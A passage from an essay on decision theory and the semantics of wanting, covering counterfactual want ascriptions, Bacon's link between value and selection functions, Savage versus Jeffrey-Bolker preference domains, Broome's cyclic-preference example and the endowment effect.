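Only the last rule agrees with expected utility theory about what Ann should do. That doesn't settle which rule is right, because it is natural to say that Ann wants to move and is staying because of the risk. More important for the general claim, all three rules make whether Ann wants something depend on how she ranks several worlds she believes possible, at most one of which is actual.

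### Al's promotion

Al wants a promotion and believes he won't get one. The example comes from Grano and Phillips-Brown (2022), in *(Counter)factual Want Ascriptions and Conditional Belief*. Suppose his belief set contains two worlds: in one the firm promotes a colleague, and in the other it leaves the post empty. Von Fintel's rule fails as follows:

1. Take the worlds compatible with what Al believes. He gets no promotion in either of them.
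2. Select the best by his preferences. Perhaps he would rather see the post stay empty.
3. Check whether he gets the promotion in all the worlds selected. He doesn't, so "Al wants a promotion" is false.

The result doesn't depend on Al's ambitions. Under the rule, the claim that an agent wants something is false whenever she believes it won't happen and trivially true whenever she believes it will, because it then happens in all the worlds she considers, including the best ones. For example, someone who is sure it will rain tomorrow would automatically want it to rain.

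Von Fintel and others tried to avoid this by adding the condition that a sentence about wanting makes sense only if the agent thinks the thing wanted might or might not happen. But "Al wants a promotion, though he believes he won't get one" makes sense, and whether it is true depends on what Al is like. Heim had also noticed the problem, using the example of a person who wants the weekend to last forever and knows it will be over in a few hours. For the opposite case, where the agent believes he will get what he wants, she offered a partial remedy of ignoring beliefs that rest on the agent's own intentions. John can then want to go to the cinema tonight although he has decided to go and hired a babysitter. This doesn't help with the rain, which John has no intentions about, or with Al.

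The other two rules also fail. Heim's requires the nearest world in Al's belief set where he gets the promotion, but the set contains no such world. Van Rooy's requires the desirability of a prospect to which Al gives zero credence, and conditioning on such a prospect is undefined. Phillips-Brown concedes in *Desiderative Lockeanism* that every existing account of wanting based on expected value, including his own, has a problem of this kind.

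An obvious response is to let Al's wants depend on some worlds that he believes are not actual, but it is hard to say which ones. The linguist Aynat Rubinstein, working mainly on another problem, proposed that the context of the conversation supplies a wider set. Her original version requires this set to include worlds from the agent's belief set where he gets what he wants, so it doesn't cover Al, whose belief set has no such worlds. Grano and Phillips-Brown drop that requirement so that the proposal can apply to Al, and take the extra worlds to be ones that are possible given the real circumstances.

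Grano and Phillips-Brown then suppose that, without Al's knowledge, envious assassins will poison him and his family if he gets the promotion. Given the real circumstances, the worlds where he gets it are horrific. The best worlds in the wider set are therefore worlds without the promotion, and the revised rule makes "Al wants a promotion" false. But Al has never thought of assassins and is looking forward to new responsibilities, so he does want it. A friend who knew about the plot might tell him "you don't want that promotion", and Grano and Phillips-Brown accept this as a legitimate use of the word, which here describes what would be good for Al rather than his state of mind.

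If we restricted the extra worlds to those Al believes the circumstances allow, we would remove the assassins, but also the promotion, because he believes the circumstances rule it out.

The solution that Grano and Phillips-Brown propose uses Al's conditional beliefs. Each agent has a selection function. They apply Al's to every world in his belief set and collect the results:

ConBel(p) = the set of all worlds f(p, w), for w in Bel

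From the world where the firm promotes his colleague, the function might select one where it promotes Al instead, and from the world where the post stays empty, one where Al fills it. The selected worlds represent what Al believes would happen if he got the promotion. He wants it if he prefers them to the worlds in ConBel(not-p), which, by centering, are just the worlds he already believes possible. The selected worlds contain no assassins, because there are none in the worlds he starts from and supposing a promotion gives him no reason to add any. This procedure is essentially Lewis's imaging without the probabilities, as Grano and Phillips-Brown acknowledge.

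If the agent regards p as open, the account should give the same results as before. Grano and Phillips-Brown ensure this by adapting a constraint that Stalnaker placed on conversation. Their version requires the selection function to choose among the worlds in the belief set where p is true, if there are any. Ann's wants before she decides therefore still depend only on her belief set.

The constraint rules out an ordinary notion of similarity. In one example, people know that John is either 170 or 180 cm tall. If they suppose that he is not 170, they should conclude that he is 180, although a world where he is 171 would be more similar to one where he is 170. So which world counts as nearest depends partly on what an agent treats as possible.

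On this account, "wish", "hope" and "be glad" involve the same comparison as "want", but under different beliefs. A person wishes for something she believes false, hopes for something she considers open and is glad of something she believes true. To be glad it will rain, she has to prefer what she expects to what she believes would happen if it stayed dry, perhaps a dull company picnic. If that is right, even satisfaction with a known fact involves a counterfactual state.

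### Ramen, bombs and heartburn

The evidence for these accounts is mostly linguistic, and a sentence about a desire may have a different structure from the desire itself. Von Fintel insists on this difference. If Alex wants the striper on the menu, it follows that she wants fish, but not just any fish dish would satisfy her desire. The word "want" could express a comparison even if the desire itself is not one. Some philosophers take desires as basic and say that "Al wants a promotion" is true because he has a desire with that content. Van Rooy starts from a functional view, on which to desire A is to behave in ways that would tend to bring A about if one's beliefs were true. Such a desire is a disposition, like Savage's preferences, and need not involve imagining the alternative.

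Even with the word "want", it isn't always clear which alternatives are being compared. In a case from Grano and Phillips-Brown, Poe is a Secretary of State who would most like to negotiate with the worse of two enemies, would next prefer to bomb that enemy, and would least like to bomb the other. The President has ruled out negotiation. "Poe wants to bomb the *worse enemy*" sounds true and "Poe wants to *bomb* the worse enemy" sounds false, although Poe's attitudes are the same in both. The difference is that the first emphasis contrasts bombing the worse enemy with bombing the other one, while the second contrasts it with negotiating. Under their more general rule, what an agent wants depends on how the agent compares what they believe would happen under the alternatives supplied by the context.

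Wanting may not require an alternative. Phillips-Brown imagines someone choosing where to eat who likes the sound of ramen and likes the sound of pizza even more. She wants ramen, even though she prefers pizza and expects to have it if she doesn't have ramen. Stalnaker's formula wrongly implies that she doesn't want ramen, unless the context replaces pizza with something worse, such as a hot dog stand. In Phillips-Brown's account, a person wants what is good enough by a standard that varies with context. Someone who hates all chores may want to mow the lawn when the only other option is washing the dishes, but not when the question is what he enjoys.

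This is a serious objection to the claim that wanting always means preferring one thing to another. It is a weaker objection to the claim that wanting requires hypothetical states. Even if the person doesn't have to compare ramen with another dinner, the good-enough account still uses an expected value for eating ramen, which is an average over worlds in which she eats it, so she has to represent that dinner.

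The linguist Elisabeth Villalta raised a problem about what an agent wants within a hypothetical state. Johnson wants pizza and believes he will get heartburn if and only if he eats it. Among the worlds compatible with his beliefs, the ones where he eats pizza are therefore exactly the ones where he gets heartburn. Any rule that determines his desires from those worlds alone must treat pizza and heartburn alike, which implies that he wants heartburn. Grano and Phillips-Brown admit that their account inherits this problem whenever the agent regards the matter as open. They suggest combining it with theories that replace complete worlds with something smaller, such as situations or propositions. If those theories are right, an agent who wants something must represent a hypothetical state and also distinguish the part that appeals to her from the parts that come with it.

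### From values to a selection function

All these accounts explain wanting by what the agent thinks would happen. Bacon reverses the explanation and starts with objective value. Let v_A(x) be the value of prospect A at world x, meaning how good it would be for A to be true, given how things are in x. This value depends on the agent's utilities but not on her credences. Suppose Ann stays in both x and y, and the new firm is thriving in x but struggling in y. The value of moving is then 80 at x and 20 at y.

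Bacon identifies the status quo with the tautologous prospect, written ⊤. Supposing something that is true in every world changes nothing, so v_⊤(x) is the value of x itself, written u(x). In both worlds where Ann stays, u(x) is 55. Bacon's status quo at a world includes whatever the agent does there, whereas the status quo in Ann's earlier deliberation was the future that would follow if she did not intervene. In a world where Ann has moved to a struggling firm, u(x) is therefore 20. The average of u(x), weighted by an agent's credences, is the desirability of the tautology, which is the baseline in van Rooy's rule.

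His main principle is that every prospect's value at a world is the value of some outcome. If Ann had moved, things would have turned out in some particular way, and moving would have been exactly as good as that outcome. So the value of moving at x must be u(z) for some world z where she moves. It can't be 50, because none of the ways her move could turn out is worth 50. Ann gets 50 by averaging over worlds where the objective value is 80 or 20.

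Bacon concludes from principles like this one that rational values fix a selection function. The proof is short if no two worlds are equally good. For any possible prospect A and any world x, the principle implies that some world where A is true has the value v_A(x). Since there are no ties, only one world has that value. The function f that maps each A and x to this world is a selection function.

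Further conditions on value make the selection function behave like Stalnaker's. If A is already true at x, making it true changes nothing, so v_A(x) = v_⊤(x) = u(x). The selected world is then x itself, a property called centering.

Another condition is that the value of "A or B" at a world equals either the value of A there or the value of B there. For example, "Ann moves" means that she moves by train or moves some other way. Suppose the world selected for "Ann moves" is one where she goes by train. By the condition, that world's value equals either the value of "Ann moves by train" or the value of "Ann moves some other way". It can't equal the second, because that is the value of a world where she doesn't take the train, and no two worlds have the same value. So the same world must be selected for "Ann moves by train", which is the consistency that theorists require of closeness.

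The conditions on value correspond to principles of conditional logic:

| Condition on value | Selection function | Conditionals |
|---|---|---|
| v_A(x) is the value of a world where A is true | Success | "If A, then A" is always true |
| Only one world where A is true has that value | Returns a single world | Either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" is true |
| If A is true at x, v_A(x) = v_⊤(x) | Centering | If A is true, "if A, then C" is true exactly when C is |
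| The value of "A or B" is the value of A or the value of B | Consistent closeness | If "if A, then B" and "if B, then A" are both true, A and B have the same consequences |

Together these give Stalnaker's logic for every prospect that is possible. The second row contains conditional excluded middle, the principle that Lewis rejected.

Real agents do value some outcomes equally. If Ann values two ways of moving at exactly 80, we can't tell from the number 80 which would have happened. A different proof allows for such ties by considering every possible set of utilities at once. Suppose the facts at x give each world where A is true a fixed weight, the weights sum to 1, and the value of A for any agent is the average of her utilities with those weights. Consider an agent who assigns 1 to worlds where C is true and 0 to the rest. The value of A for her is the total weight of the worlds where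 A and C are both true. By Bacon's principle, it must also be the value of some outcome, so it is 0 or 1. This holds for every C, so if there are finitely many worlds, one of them must have all the weight. That world is the selected world for every agent, including those with ties.

### Whether value comes first

Once the selection function is in place, both directions of explanation fit one equation:

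v_A(x) = u(f(A, x))

Someone who knows what would have happened and how good each world is can compute the value of every prospect. If their values have no ties, they can also work out what would have happened from the value of every prospect. The equation does not show whether values or facts about what would have happened are more basic, just as being able to calculate a circle's radius from its area does not show that area is more basic than radius.

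The best argument for putting value first is that agents need values to deliberate anyway. If an agent can't deliberate without assigning values to options she rejects, and those values satisfy Bacon's conditions, then she is already committed to there being a fact about what would have happened. This approach doesn't require a separate theory of similarity between worlds, and such theories have their own problems, as the example of John's height shows.

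But suppose somebody is indifferent between all worlds. Every prospect has the same value for him at every world, so nothing about what would have happened follows from his values. Yet his glass would still have broken if he had dropped it. Or suppose Ann comes to dislike big cities, and the value of moving falls from 80 to 30. This doesn't change what would have happened if she had moved. The proof that allows for ties avoids both problems by using every possible set of utilities, but only because the weights are the same for all of them, and those weights already describe what would have happened, independently of anybody's values.

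The natural reading is again that Ann values moving at 80 because she would have had a good job at a thriving firm, not the other way round. Bacon's result shows that the two are linked tightly enough that a philosopher who accepts his principles about value has a reason to accept conditional excluded middle. Likewise, anyone who is confident that conditional excluded middle fails has a reason to doubt those principles.

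In this framework, the objective value of the actual world is v_⊤ at that world, and it doesn't depend on any other world. The arguments from deliberation and wanting concern prospects that may be false, so they allow for an agent who simply finds her actual situation good. But finding it good doesn't by itself give her a value for anything else.

### If no single world would have obtained

In the variant where a lottery would have decided Ann's team, she declines to move and the firm never holds the lottery. Bacon's principle still makes the value of moving either 80 or 20. A defender of Stalnaker can say that it is indeterminate which value is correct, and that Ann's expected value is 50 because she divides her credence evenly between the two.

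If conditional excluded middle is false, there may be no particular team she would have joined if she had moved. The obvious alternative is to let the value of moving at a world be the average value of the possible results, weighted by their chances. Moving is then worth 50 at every world where she stays, and since no outcome has a value of 50, the main principle fails. The condition on "or" also fails, because "joins the good team or joins the bad team" is worth 50 but neither disjunct is. Values then fix at most a probabilistic selection function, like the one Gallow uses, rather than one that returns a single world.

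Ann's decision is unaffected, since moving is worth 50 and staying 55 on either view. Grano and Phillips-Brown note that their semantics of wanting would also work just as well if the selection function returned a set of worlds instead of a single world. Al's conditional beliefs would then include several ways his promotion might go. Whether he wanted it could depend on how he weighed the good ones against the bad, as was already the case for Sue and her insurance.

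Bacon's principle makes more difference to hindsight. Suppose Ann asks how much she lost by declining. If the principle holds, she either missed a gain of 25 or escaped a loss of 35, even if nothing could ever settle which. Without it, we can say only that she turned down an even chance of each.

Statisticians face a similar choice when they estimate the effects of a treatment. The most common approach assumes that each patient has a definite outcome under the treatment she did not receive. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, drop this assumption and treat causal inference as predicting how a finite population would fare under each treatment. In Ann's case, that would mean predicting how a group of people would do if they moved and if they stayed, without assuming there is a fact about which team each person who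 stayed would have joined. These predictions still involve hypothetical states, because they concern treatments that some people will never receive.

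## Which hypothetical states an agent can be asked to rank

Ann can't decide whether to move without valuing an option she will reject. Theories that derive an agent's credences and utilities from her preferences require her to rank much more than the options she is choosing between. The set of things a theory requires an agent to rank is called the theory's domain of preference. In Savage's theory, this domain includes acts that Ann could never perform and believes to be impossible.

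### Nine acts for Ann

Savage's agent must rank every act, where an act is any function from states to consequences. Ann's table has two states and three consequences (her old job, a job at a thriving new firm and a job at a struggling one), so she must rank 3 × 3 = 9 acts.

| | Not thriving → old job | Not thriving → job at struggling firm | Not thriving → job at thriving firm |
|---|---|---|---|
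| **Thriving → old job** | Stay | Move only if the firm is struggling | Impossible |
| **Thriving → job at thriving firm** | Move only if the firm is thriving | Move | Impossible |
| **Thriving → job at struggling firm** | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Ann is choosing between two of these acts, staying and moving. She could perform two more if she found out how the firm was doing before she decided. Each of the other five has her working at a thriving firm when the firm is struggling, or at a struggling firm when it is thriving. With five states and ten consequences, she would have 100,000 acts to rank.

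An act that has the same consequence in every state is a constant act. Staying is one, since Ann has her old job either way. "A job at a thriving new firm, whatever condition the firm is in" is another. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that Savage's proof depends on every consequence having a constant act, although he never lists this as an axiom. He also assumes that acts can be cut and pasted, meaning that for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that matches one of them if the event occurs and the other if it doesn't. Cutting and pasting the three constant acts produces all nine acts in Ann's table.

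Savage's own examples become strange under this assumption. The cook with five good eggs and a doubtful sixth must rank an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. In another, a woman who bought a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit sits on a hot beach while her friends swim, yet the constant act for "a refreshing swim with friends" gives her the swim anyway. Gaifman and Liu accept that the cook can imagine a miracle, but they doubt that he should have to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options and give it a utility. They don't object to hypothetical cases in general, since nearly every example in decision theory is one.

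### What the impossible acts are for

Savage wanted to prove a representation theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility. In Savage's version, her preferences determine a unique set of credences, as well as her utilities apart from the zero and unit of the scale.

Ann's preference for staying fits a credence of 0.5 that the firm is thriving and a value of 55 for her old job. It also fits a credence of 0.9 and a value of 75, because moving would then be worth 74. Her preferences among the additional acts narrow this down in three steps:

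1. **Ranking consequences.** Ann values one consequence above another if she prefers its constant act.
2. **Comparing probabilities.** Take a better prize and a worse one. If Ann would rather get the better prize in the event of E than in the event of F, with the worse prize otherwise, she considers E more probable. When there are enough events to compare, such as long series of coin tosses, these comparisons give each event a numerical probability.
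3. **Measuring utilities.** Once the probabilities are known, gambles place each consequence on a scale, as a 7/12 chance of a thriving firm did for Ann's old job.

Comparing probabilities requires only two constant acts, one for each prize. Savage needs the other constant acts to rank the remaining consequences and measure their utilities. They let him treat a consequence as having the same utility in every state.

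### Bolker's objection

The mathematician Ethan Bolker thought it "unreasonable to ask a decision maker to express preferences" about events or lotteries that the decision maker believes cannot occur. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) quotes this objection, along with Bolker's remark that it could just as well have been named after Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his own theory was that it didn't use gambles or any other causal notion.

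A gamble makes one thing depend causally on another. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that delivers fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't determine the weather, so to rank this gamble a person has to imagine a world with different causal relations from the ones she believes in.

A defender of Savage could answer that the gambles are only a measuring device, so Ann only has to be able to rank them, even if nobody could offer them to her. But it isn't clear what her ranking would measure. To make sense of having a job at a thriving firm in a state where that firm isn't thriving, she might imagine that a different firm had hired her, or that the reports of trouble were false. Those are different outcomes and may have different values. Or she could carry over the 80 that the job is worth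 when the firm is thriving. Her preference would then come from her utility, while the theorem is supposed to derive the utility from the preference.

Gaifman and Liu think people form even their ordinary preferences this way. The cook decides what to do with the sixth egg by considering how likely it is to be rotten and how much he would mind washing a saucer, not by consulting a ranking of acts. This weakens the claim that rankings of impossible acts are evidence of what an agent believes and values, though it doesn't affect the mathematics of Savage's theorem.

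### Fewer constant acts

Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's framework does not need most of the constant acts. They require only two, one better than the other, and assign the worse a utility of 0 and the better a utility of 1. They then measure the utility of every other consequence within the states where it can occur.

Suppose Ann's present firm might double her pay. Her old job on double pay would be worth 105 to her, compared with 55 on her usual pay, and she could have either whatever happens to the new firm. These are the two constant acts. To measure the job at the thriving firm, we ask her to compare two other acts:

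- Move if the new firm is thriving, and otherwise stay on the usual pay.
- Stay on double pay if the new firm is thriving and a coin lands heads, and otherwise stay on the usual pay.

Ann's credence that the firm is thriving is 0.5, so she has a 0.25 chance of double pay under the second act. If she is indifferent, the job at the thriving firm has a utility of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 on the new scale. That is 80 on the old scale, halfway between 55 and 105. We can work out this value without asking Ann to consider a contradictory state in which the firm is both thriving and not thriving.

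In general, let A be an event in which some act produces the consequence, and let B be a part of A. We look for the largest B such that the agent likes getting the consequence throughout A at least as much as getting the better constant consequence in B. In both cases, she gets the worse constant consequence the rest of the time. The utility of the consequence is then P(B)/P(A). (Small changes cover consequences that are better than the better constant act or worse than the worse one.)

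This result covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, which Gaifman and Liu call simple acts or gambles. Savage had considered this restriction and acknowledged that even a human lifespan, rounded to the nearest microsecond, has only finitely many possible values. But he thought the same argument would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics, where they are very useful. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system is meant to be a philosophical foundation for personal probability, which only has to handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. Their approach also requires the agent to consider fewer events. Savage's proof needs at least as many events as there are real numbers, whereas theirs can work with only as many as there are whole numbers.

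Their repair seems worthwhile despite its limitation, since no real decision involves infinitely many consequences that the agent can tell apart. It still leaves some awkward acts. The two constant consequences must be possible in every state, so Ann can't use her old job, which isn't possible if her present firm has closed. She would need something like money in the bank instead. She also has to rank "move only if the firm is thriving", even if she has no way of finding out whether it is. Unlike the five impossible acts, though, this is one she can understand.

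### Ranking propositions instead of acts

In Jeffrey's theory, everything the agent ranks is a proposition, with no separate categories for acts, states and consequences. Bolker (1967) provided the theory's representation theorem in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, and the theory is now usually called the Jeffrey-Bolker theory.

In Bolker's theory, an agent ranks propositions from a Boolean algebra, which means that if the set contains A and B, it also contains "not A" and "A or B". Bolker excludes the proposition that is false in every world. The agent therefore ranks "I move", "the firm is thriving" and "I move and the firm is thriving", but not "the firm is thriving and not thriving". When the agent combines prospects with "or", they keep the probabilities the agent already gives them, so the agent never has to imagine that a coin toss determines whether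 the weather is fine.

Besides requiring that the agent can compare any two prospects, that her preferences are transitive and that they are continuous in a technical sense, the theory has two main axioms:

- **Averaging.** If A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
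- **Impartiality.** Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. We can test whether she considers them equally probable by joining each one to a third prospect C that she likes more or less than them. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", they are equally probable. The axiom requires this test to have the same result for every suitable C. (No two of the three prospects can be true together.)

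To see why the test works, suppose A and B are each worth 50 and C is worth 80. If A and C each have a probability of 0.2, "A or C" is worth 65. "B or C" is also worth 65 if B's probability is 0.2, but 70 if B's probability is 0.1, because C then has more weight in the average. Broome admits that this explanation presupposes the expected utility theory that the axiom is supposed to support. He adds that Savage's axiom for comparing probabilities with prizes has the same weakness.

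Averaging also explains why the domain can't include anything the agent gives probability zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, but the axiom requires it to be worse. Averaging isn't enough for the theorem, though. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains that it allows preferences that no combination of probabilities and utilities can represent, and that impartiality excludes those preferences.

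In Bolker's algebra, every prospect divides into narrower ones, so a single world is never a prospect. Broome illustrates this with a refreshing swim, which Savage treated as a consequence. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these are. In this theory, the value of every prospect depends partly on the agent's beliefs.

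### Two Anns with the same preferences

The price of the smaller domain is that preferences no longer determine a unique set of credences. If we set the utility of the tautology to zero, the following changes leave every preference the same:

new credence(A) = credence(A) × (1 + c × U(A))

new utility(A) = U(A) / (1 + c × U(A))

Here c can be any number that keeps 1 + c × U(A) positive for every prospect. Suppose again that Ann gives each combination of her choice and the firm's condition a credence of one quarter, so that the tautology is worth 52.5. We subtract that from each of her utilities. With c = 0.02, the results are as follows:

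| Prospect | Credence | Utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, firm thriving | 0.25 | 27.5 | 0.39 | 17.7 |
| Moves, firm not thriving | 0.25 | −32.5 | 0.09 | −92.9 |
| Stays | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Moves | 0.50 | −2.5 | 0.48 | −2.6 |

The order of the four prospects, and of any others we could form from them, hasn't changed, but Ann's credences have. The original Ann thinks the firm has an even chance of thriving whether she moves or stays. The new Ann also gives it an even chance if she stays, but an 82% chance if she moves, and she dreads a struggling firm much more. Both have the same preferences among propositions, so we can't tell from those preferences which of them considers moving to be evidence that the firm is thriving, which was the whole difficulty in the case of the hunch.

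Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explain how other theories get unique credences: they use more preferences as data, including preferences between causally impossible gambles. In Bolker and Jeffrey's own theory, an agent's credences are unique only if her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case, any c other than zero makes 1 + c × U(A) negative for some prospect, so c must be zero. Broome notes that it is hard to say in intuitive terms what would make someone's preferences unbounded in this way.

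How serious the loss of uniqueness is depends on what the theorem is for. For a preference functionalist, who takes preferences to determine credences, the two Anns would be the same person, and there would be no fact about how likely she thinks it is that the firm will thrive if she moves. That is hard to believe, since we could ask her. If credences are states of mind in their own right, we can add her judgements about which prospects are more probable and use them to choose between the columns. A commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues goes further and suggests taking the laws of probability and Jeffrey's averaging formula as axioms instead of deriving them from preferences. On either of these last two views, losing uniqueness is a smaller problem than having to rank miracles.

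### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues support the Jeffrey-Bolker theory for a further reason. They start from the idea that an agent is a physical system in the world that it reasons about, and they propose two requirements for a theory of such an agent:

- **Richness.** The domain includes every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about itself, such as "I will move".
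- **Austerity.** The domain includes only what the agent believes to be genuinely possible.

They argue that Savage's theory isn't austere, because it requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including one that produces a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. They also argue that it isn't rich, because it puts acts and states in separate categories. Ann can have credences about how the new firm is doing, but not about whether she will move. This fits Levi's view that a deliberating agent has no credences about what she will do. Elliott argues that she can have them. If he is right, Savage's framework leaves out some of her beliefs.

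In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "I move" is a proposition like any other, with a probability and a desirability. Herrmann and colleagues treat the theory as a framework for representing beliefs and values, to which a causal decision theorist can add a causal rule for choosing. But if acts are ordinary propositions, nothing distinguishes "I move" from "it rains", which Ann can't control. Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* suggests that an agent sees herself as controlling the answer to a question when the probabilities she gives the possible answers track their desirability.

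One commenter on the post objects to austerity, arguing that events with probability zero can happen. For example, a physical constant has some exact value, even though each exact value has probability zero. Bolker's algebra avoids this problem because it contains propositions about ranges of values, each with nonzero probability, but none about a single exact value.

A more serious problem is that austerity rules out some preferences that people have. If Al gives his promotion a probability of zero, it isn't in his domain, so he can't prefer it to anything, even though he wants it. Once Ann has declined the offer for good, she can't rank moving below staying, even though she declined because she preferred to stay.

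Bolker's objection doesn't support a requirement this strict. It concerns things the agent believes *cannot* occur, and Al believes only that his promotion *won't*. He knows what it would involve, unlike someone trying to imagine a good omelet made with a rotten egg. Giving both the promotion and the omelet a probability of zero hides this difference. A theory that covers Al's wants has to violate strict austerity. In the discussion below the post, one commenter accepts that strict austerity rules out some counterfactual states and calls this an advantage, partly because many useful thoughts about them can be recast as lessons for later choices. The commenter also concedes that some causal versions of the Jeffrey-Bolker theory may violate it.

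### Maurice's holiday

Even when every outcome is possible, an agent may have to rank pairs of outcomes that nobody could offer her as alternatives. In an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, so they appear to violate transitivity. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) examines what Broome concludes from this example.

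Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, but not if he turned down Rome. "Staying at home" therefore covers two outcomes, which he ranks differently:

home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking is transitive. It also means Maurice must prefer staying home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if he chooses between home and the mountains, staying home means turning down the mountains, not Rome. Savage's definition of preference as what a person would choose doesn't apply here, because the choice it requires is contradictory. Broome calls a preference practical if a choice could reveal it. Maurice can have practical preferences about only three of the six possible pairs of his four outcomes.

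The Jeffrey-Bolker theory can make some sense of the other three, because an agent can prefer one proposition to another without ever having to choose between them. Maurice can't be given a choice between having turned down Rome to stay at home and going mountaineering, but both are possible, and he may find news of one more welcome than news of the other.

Broome worries that this kind of redescription is always available. If we describe every option by what the agent turned down, Maurice has six outcomes, since he can choose home, Rome or the mountains over either of the other two. Each of the three pairwise choices he could face involves two outcomes that appear in no other choice, so his choices can never form a circle. Transitivity would then constrain only preferences that nobody can observe.

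Broome offers two ways to prevent this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require the agent to be indifferent when the difference gives him no rational ground for a preference. Either way, some preferences are irrational in themselves. This is a problem for what Broome's *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) calls moderate Humeanism, the view that no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preferences are. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either accept every pattern of practical preferences or give up Humeanism.

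The philosopher James Dreier proposed a milder test. Maurice is rational if, when he imagines the impossible choice, he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to going to the mountains. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing and likes Rome even more, but visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She prefers the mountains to staying at home, whatever she turned down. She therefore fails Dreier's test, although her choices make just as much sense as Maurice's once visiting Rome is divided into two outcomes, according to whether she could have stayed at home.

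Mamou's own reply is that the agent's representation of the problem settles which differences matter. Decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he spends his holiday, there are three outcomes and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, there are four and his preferences are transitive. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and decision theory provides no way to choose between them. Mamou thinks we therefore need a separate theory of how agents should represent their decisions, and that Jeffrey's theory needs it as much as Savage's. Jeffrey's theory gives "staying at home" a desirability that averages over looking like a coward and not looking like one, but Maurice can still say that he wasn't choosing this broad prospect.

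Under this reply, transitivity still constrains an agent whose concerns are fixed. The reply is weaker against someone who discovers a new concern each time his choices form a circle. But what Maurice cares about is a fact about him, and some of the evidence for it comes from choices he could actually make. If he is worried about how he looks to other people, he should be happy to stay at home when nobody will ever know that he could have gone to the mountains. If he still chooses the mountains in that case, his choice needs a different explanation.

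## The status quo as a point of comparison

In Ann's table, staying in her job is one of two options, and she values it in the same way as moving. Bacon also valued the status quo like any other prospect when he identified it with the tautologous one. But the status quo can also serve as a reference point, the state against which an agent counts other states as gains or losses. It then changes how much Ann values moving, and can do so even if she can no longer stay.

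In expected utility theory, the status quo matters only if it is one of the options. If two people have the same credences, utilities and options, the theory recommends the same choice to both, even if their current situations differ.

### Preferences between changes

In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright analysed a preference as a preference between changes. If Ann prefers p to q, there is some change from her present situation that she would rather see than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), he distinguished four situations she might start from:

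| Ann now has | If she prefers p to q, she would rather | than |
|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | lose q and keep p | lose p and keep q |
| p but not q | stay as she is | swap p for q |
| q but not p | swap q for p | stay as she is |
| Neither | get p without q | get q without p |

Suppose Ann prefers a permanent contract to a company car. If she has both, this means she would rather give up the car than the contract. If she has neither, it means she would rather be offered the contract than the car.

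Every row compares the same two end states, p without q and q without p. Von Wright adopted this as a principle, which logicians call expansion: an agent prefers p to q exactly when she prefers "p and not q" to "q and not p". So although he defined preference through changes from the present, his logic does not allow a preference to depend on where the agent starts. If Ann prefers the contract to the car when she has neither, then once she has the contract she must also refuse to swap it for the car.

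His comparisons also hold everything else equal. In an example from *Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007), a walker who values his raincoat above his umbrella might still give up the raincoat if losing the umbrella meant losing his boots as well. That choice depends on the boots, so a fair comparison has to include them on both sides or on neither. The paper's logic therefore groups possible situations into classes whose members agree on all the other things, and compares situations only within a class.

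Von Wright's version is stricter than it sounds. Ann prefers working at home to working in the office only if she does so whether her manager is bearable or unbearable, and likewise for every other unrelated circumstance. Few of her preferences would meet this condition. Moving also changes many things at once, so Ann can use preferences that hold everything else equal to judge single features of the new job, but not to decide whether to take it.

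### The price of a mug

Von Wright's assumption that the starting point makes no difference can be tested. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment in which 77 students at Simon Fraser University were randomly assigned to three groups. Sellers received a university coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0.25 to $9.25. Buyers, who had no mug, said whether they would buy one at each price. Choosers, who also had no mug, chose at each price between receiving a mug and receiving that amount of money.

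| Group | Starts with | Chooses between | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | A mug | Keeping it and swapping it for money | $7.12 |
| Choosers | Neither | Getting a mug and getting money | $3.12 |
| Buyers | Their own money | Keeping it and swapping it for a mug | $2.87 |

At every price, a seller and a chooser face the same two end states, leaving with a mug or leaving with the money. By the expansion principle, they should put the same price on the mug, but the sellers wanted more than twice as much as the choosers. Buyers and choosers gave similar prices, so most of the difference came from reluctance to part with a mug rather than with cash. Economists call this the endowment effect.

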